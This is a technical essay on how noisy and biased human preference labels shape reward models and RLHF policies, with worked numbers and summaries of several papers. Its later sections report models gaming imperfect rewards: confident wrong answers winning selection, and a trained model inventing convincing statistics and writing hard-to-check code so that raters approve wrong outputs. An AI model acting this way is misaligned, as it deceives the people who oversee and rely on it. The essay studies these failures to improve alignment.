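Majority voting loses the most information when raters are accurate, because the first two labels usually make the answer clear and the fifth rarely changes it. Keeping the vote count recovers some of that information, giving 0.13 bits when raters are 60% accurate. Labeling different pairs also covers more features, which helps the reward model judge answers it hasn't seen.

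The table is based on the assumption that the reward model can combine weak evidence from similar pairs. In a test set, each label needs to be right on its own, so a majority vote may be worth the cost of the extra labels.

Repeated labels are also the only direct way to see which pairs divide people, because a single label can't show disagreement. Five raters will be unanimous 59% of the time on a pair where 90% of people prefer the same answer, but only 6% of the time on a pair where people are evenly split.

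A developer with a budget of 5,000 labels could therefore label 4,000 pairs once each and use the other 1,000 labels to have five raters judge each of 200 more pairs. Those 200 pairs would show how often raters disagree and which raters tend to differ from the rest. If some of those pairs had gold answers, the developer could also check whether the raters who differ are the ones making mistakes.

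## What the reward model learns from these labels

When a pair has only one label, no other label can correct a mistake, so the reward model trains on it as if it were a real preference. Random errors make the reward model's scores less extreme and slow its learning. Errors that labelers share change which answers score highest, and the policy then learns to produce more of those answers.

### How random error shrinks the scores

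Suppose raters click on the wrong answer by accident with probability η, whatever the two answers are. If the true score difference in A's favour is d, the labels favour A with probability

(1 − η) · σ(d) + η · (1 − σ(d))

When the true reward difference d is 2, raters who make no labeling errors choose A 88.1% of the time. If they mistakenly record the opposite choice 20% of the time, A's share falls to 0.8 × 88.1% + 0.2 × 11.9%, or 72.8%. The reward model learns the difference that predicts this share, which is log(0.728 / 0.272), or 0.99. It still ranks A above B, but the difference it learns is about half the true one.

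If each label is flipped with probability η, the reward model still learns the correct order of the answers as long as η is below one half, because the better answer still wins most of its comparisons with the worse one. Small reward gaps are multiplied by 1 − 2η, and large gaps shrink proportionally more. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, even an answer that should always lose wins a fifth of its comparisons, so no learned gap can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

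| Labels that are wrong by accident | A true gap of 2 becomes | Largest possible gap | Labels needed near a tie, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | No limit | 1 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.31 | 0.41 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 100 |

Smaller gaps make the trained policy choose the higher-scoring answer less often. If A and B were the only possible answers, the frozen copy gave each one half the time, and β were 1, the policy would give A 73% of the time instead of 88%. Lowering β to about 0.5 would restore the 88% for this pair, but would overcorrect or undercorrect pairs whose gaps shrank by a different factor.

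Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show how to undo the shrinkage. They write a for η / (1 − η) and use this loss, where d is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's:

loss = −log[ (e^d + a) / (e^d + 1) ]

With a, the rate of accidental errors, set to 0.25, labels that would otherwise have produced a gap of 0.99 produce a gap of 2. Christiano and colleagues made the same correction for careless answers in 2017, with a at about 0.05. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which makes them wrong by accident 5% of the time.

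The developer can't observe η, so Wang and colleagues treat a as a setting to tune. They prove that setting a too high does no harm, assuming that the better answer would win every comparison if raters made no mistakes. But if raters make no mistakes and split 80–20 because their tastes differ, a developer who assumes that a fifth of the labels are wrong would estimate an infinite reward gap when the true gap is 1.39.

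### Why the model can be more accurate than its raters

A reward model scores answers by their features, so correct labels on other pairs can outweigh a wrong label on one. Suppose correct answers share a feature that the model can detect, and raters pick the correct answer in 60% of pairs. The model only has to learn whether the feature should raise or lower an answer's score. With 101 labels on 101 different pairs, there is a 98% chance that most of the labels are correct. If they are, the model would be right about every new pair that differs in this feature, even though each rater is wrong 40% of the time.

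Real models have to learn many features at once, so the number of labels matters more. Accidental errors at rate η multiply the slope of the choice probability by 1 − 2η. Fisher information depends on the square of that slope, so near a tie the developer needs 1 / (1 − 2η)² times as many labels (the last column of the table). Away from a tie, the multiple is larger. With a 20% error rate, the developer needs 5.2 times as many labels at a true gap of 2, compared with 2.8 times near a tie.

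### Training policies on deliberately wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how much such errors harm a policy. They used DPO to train small models to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. A larger model supplied the correct labels, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. The larger model then judged how often the trained policy's output beat the starting policy's.

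Below a 30% error rate, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This roughly matches the table for a fixed number of labels, since the number needed rises slowly with the error rate at first and then very steeply. The policies still beat their starting point more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but less than half the time with purely random labels.

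Gao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences in one dataset were wrong by an expert standard. If all of those errors were random, a developer would need 2.6 to 15 times as many labels for nearly tied pairs as they would without the errors.

In other experiments, moderate random error also did limited damage. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a policy trained with DPO on planning tasks won 83.0% of comparisons with 10% of labels reversed and 79.6% with 30% reversed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that people mislabelled 5–10% of clips. Simulated errors at those rates did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

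Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of error: reversing labels at random, making mistakes more often on close pairs, and adding random noise to each answer's score. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of these errors favoured long or confident answers, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors that raters share.

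### When raters reward confidence

Suppose raters' choices follow a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 points for a confident tone. A reward model trained on their labels learns both weights. With 100 labels from pairs that differ only in tone, the estimated weight on tone has a standard error of about 0.26. With 10,000 such labels, the standard error falls to 0.03. The developer wanted correctness, so the weight on tone should be 0, but adding labels only makes the estimate of 1.5 more precise.

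Now suppose an honest writer would hedge the answer to a hard question. The policy gives a correct, cautious answer 60% of the time, a wrong, cautious one 30% of the time and a wrong, confident one 10% of the time. Their scores are 1, 0 and 1.5. The developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen answer is correct only if the sample includes a correct answer and no confident wrong one, which has probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.

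| Answers sampled | Average score of the answer kept | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.01 | 72% |
| 4 | 1.16 | 65% |
| 8 | 1.28 | 43% |
| 32 | 1.48 | 3% |

The score rises throughout, while correctness rises briefly and then collapses. Yet this reward model would do well on an ordinary test. Given random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it picks the correct one 75% of the time, compared with 64% for its raters. It fails because the quarter of pairs it gets wrong contain the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones selection picks.

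Training a policy has the same effect. The best policy for these scores would answer correctly 69% of the time with β at 1, but only 33% with β at 0.2. On coding problems, many of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested similarly chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew, up to 32.

Corrections for random error don't solve this and can make it worse. The ordinary loss has its largest gradient on labels that contradict the model, while Wang and colleagues' loss treats those labels as mistakes and gives them little weight. Suppose the model already scores the confident answer 4 points above the cautious one, and a careful rater chooses the cautious one. The gradient from that label has a magnitude of 0.98 under the ordinary loss and 0.05 under theirs with a set to 0.25.

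*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label errors with errors that depended on the answers' length. When at least 20% of labels had length-dependent errors, a DPO variant designed to resist noise did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which reduces the influence of pairs whose ranking is easily disturbed, did best. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead learns to estimate from each pair how likely its label is to be reversed. It beat methods that assume a single error rate, but the errors were simulated. If most real raters make the same error, a model can't easily learn that it is an error.

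A shared difference between people's judgements and the true reward may also explain a result in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026). For two datasets of a simulated hand handling a pen, people's labels contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons. The paper calls these contradictions noise and simulates them by reversing labels at random. But random mistakes alone would not push the rate above 50%, so unless these rates are due to chance, people were judging the movements by something that the true reward penalised or left out.

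### Pairs that raters agree on

A developer might try to avoid errors by training only on pairs with high agreement among labelers. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. In one pair, all 22 labelers preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, about a road trip, they split 11 to 11.

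The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate and learned fastest, while the one trained on the low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

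They also measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of news summaries, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship.

| Training pairs | Factual consistency | Coherence | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Balanced range | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
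| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that developers should include pairs with a range of agreement levels. That seems right for coherence and relevance, but the high-agreement pairs gave much better results for factual consistency. The differences may also be unreliable, because the model trained on the balanced set scored 0.35 on consistency and the one trained on the random set scored 0.69, even though they note that the two sets had similar levels of agreement.

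Finally, Gooding and Mansoor trained a small summariser with each reward model and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with human-written ones. The balanced set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. The high-agreement model had good accuracy and matched the experts fairly well, but training with it didn't improve two of the three overlap scores. They suggest that a reward model can learn superficial signs of quality from easy pairs.

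Easy labels can teach a reward model to judge hard pairs only if the same features decide both. For example, a rater who knows nothing about South Africa can still reject an answer that names a footballer as its president. If the model learns from such pairs to prefer the correct name, and has the knowledge to check it, it can also reject an answer that names Jacob Zuma instead of his successor, Cyril Ramaphosa. If it learns only to reject names from outside politics, it will accept Zuma. Both rules fit the easy labels equally well, so a developer needs some hard pairs with gold answers to find out which one the model learned.

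### Accurate reward models and good policies

Frick and colleagues compared reward-model accuracy with policy quality directly. They used each of nine reward models to choose a set of training pairs, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies and some unmodified models. The table shows five of the nine reward models.

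| Reward model | Correct answers picked, average of five benchmarks | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |

The best policy's score corresponds to beating the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model. InternLM2's smaller reward model was less accurate than the larger one on these benchmarks but produced a better policy.

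A reward model's accuracy at predicting individual human votes correlated most strongly with policy quality (0.77). How well it ranked whole language models barely predicted policy quality, and RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with it. Accuracy on the reward model's weakest types of prompt was a better predictor than average accuracy, which Frick and colleagues attribute to training exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

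The correlation of 0.77 is based on nine reward models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked it from many measures. They also used votes from Arena visitors to test both the reward models and the policies, so a reward model that shared the visitors' taste in style would have done well on both tests.

### Finding and reducing shortcuts

A developer can test for such a taste by giving the reward model two versions of one answer with the same facts, one of them longer, more confident or full of headings. Any difference in score comes from the style. With existing votes, she can instead add style to the choice model:

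P(A over B) = σ( q_A − q_B + γ · (length of A − length of B) )

Here q is quality apart from length, and γ is how much raters reward each extra word. Suppose A is 200 words longer than B and wins 73% of the time, which is a gap of 1.0 in log-odds. If γ is 0.004, length accounts for 0.8 of that gap. If both answers were the same length, the remaining 0.2 would give A a win rate of only 55%. The method can overcorrect, because some longer answers win by including something useful.

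When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' Arena scores for style, the reward models' accuracy on human votes predicted those scores slightly less well, while their accuracy on pairs with a known correct answer predicted them as well as before. The votes therefore probably reflected, in part, a shared taste for style.

One way to reduce a reward model's dependence on style is to add training pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. The OffsetBias reward model was trained on data that its developers call debiased. On Frick and colleagues' coding pairs, where always choosing the longer answer gave 31% accuracy, OffsetBias picked the correct answer 74% of the time, more than any other model in the comparison. Two other reward models of the same size scored 52% and 54%. The three models differ in more than their treatment of bias, so the whole gap can't be attributed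 to debiasing.

Another approach gives the model style as a separate input. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four measurements to a reward model's text input: length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal, and how closely it matches the prompt. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their best model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Adding length alone raised it to 75%, although the chosen answers averaged only 16 characters more than the rejected ones (956 against 940).

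Accuracy here means matching the crowd's choices, so a model gets credit for copying the crowd's shortcuts. Separate inputs make those shortcuts easier to see, and a developer could remove the weight on length before training a policy. But the part of the model that processes the text can still pick up length. Oprea and Bâra didn't train a policy to test the effect of their changes.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

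*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model affects the people who judge its outputs, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes a full set of tests.

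The raters had relevant skills but little time. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For APPS, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial round and earned more for correct verdicts.

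The researchers trained the policies on three reward signals. For QuALITY, they trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena preferences and another on people's judgments of arguments about the passages. For APPS, raters usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This check had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

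For 250 questions per task, raters then judged the model's outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The last column covers questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
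| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper reports that false positives rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs.

The raters worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual raters got worse, including 90% of those who judged programs.

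Wen and colleagues found that the earlier QuALITY model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, while the trained model argued consistently for its choice and invented more convincing evidence. One rater said they agreed because of statistics that the model had made up. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a rater wrote. In one case, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

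When the researchers trained models directly on correctness as a check, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the problem came mostly from the reward signals and wasn't an inevitable result of training.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that these were ordinary training conditions. They found from the code that the QuALITY reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only its beginning, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so training could reward little besides persuasive writing.

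They repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, a newer policy model that could read the full passage, and different prompting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It didn't fall this time, even with the passages cut, so that decline depends on more than the missing text.

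Chandna and colleagues also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short. They suspect that a tight limit on program length encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't rerun that experiment. They didn't repeat the human study in any setting either, so they can't say whether raters would have approved more wrong answers from their more accurate model. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

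According to their account, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either. That limitation is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing passages. Its raters also had the passage on screen, though they had little time to read it.

The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers from a policy trained this way. The reward model in the QuALITY experiments was like a rater who has never heard of Zuma or Ramaphosa and chooses by style. The study shows how badly training can go when the reward contains almost no information about correctness. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the reward usually contains some of that information.

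### How training changes the next labels

Developers often collect new labels on the trained policy's outputs, and Wen and colleagues' error rates suggest that these labels can be much less informative than labels on its outputs before training. If raters' errors were equally common on correct and incorrect programs, each verdict would have provided 0.10 bits of information about a program's correctness before training and 0.005 bits after. For the QuALITY model trained on judgments of arguments, most verdicts after training were wrong, so accepting them would have been less accurate than guessing at random.

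Training removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss, even if the policy learns no new way to mislead them. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are correct, 30 have errors that raters notice and 10 have errors that they miss. Raters approve 70 answers. After training, only 3 answers have errors that raters notice. If the other 27 are now correct, 87 answers are correct. If training only hid the errors in those 27, 60 answers are correct. Raters approve 97 answers in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the approval rate which policy she has.

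Comparisons have the same weakness. Neither answer has a noticeable error in 49% of random pairs before training and 94% afterwards. Raters can judge those pairs only by style, even if one answer is wrong. This can lead to the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe.

New labels can still correct a reward model that no longer matches its raters' judgments. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser from 2017 that learned to earn a high word-overlap score with barely readable text. Anyone shown such a summary would reject it, so a reward model trained on a few new comparisons would score it lower. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels as their policies changed.

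More labels from the same raters don't help when those raters prefer the wrong answer. In the example with the hedged question, raters choose the confident wrong answer over the cautious correct one 62% of the time, so another 1,000 of their labels would mostly favour the wrong answer too. The developer needs labels from people who can check the answer using gold answers, better tools or hindsight feedback. If those labels always favoured the correct answer, they would have to make up about a fifth of the labels on such pairs for the reward model to score the correct answer higher.
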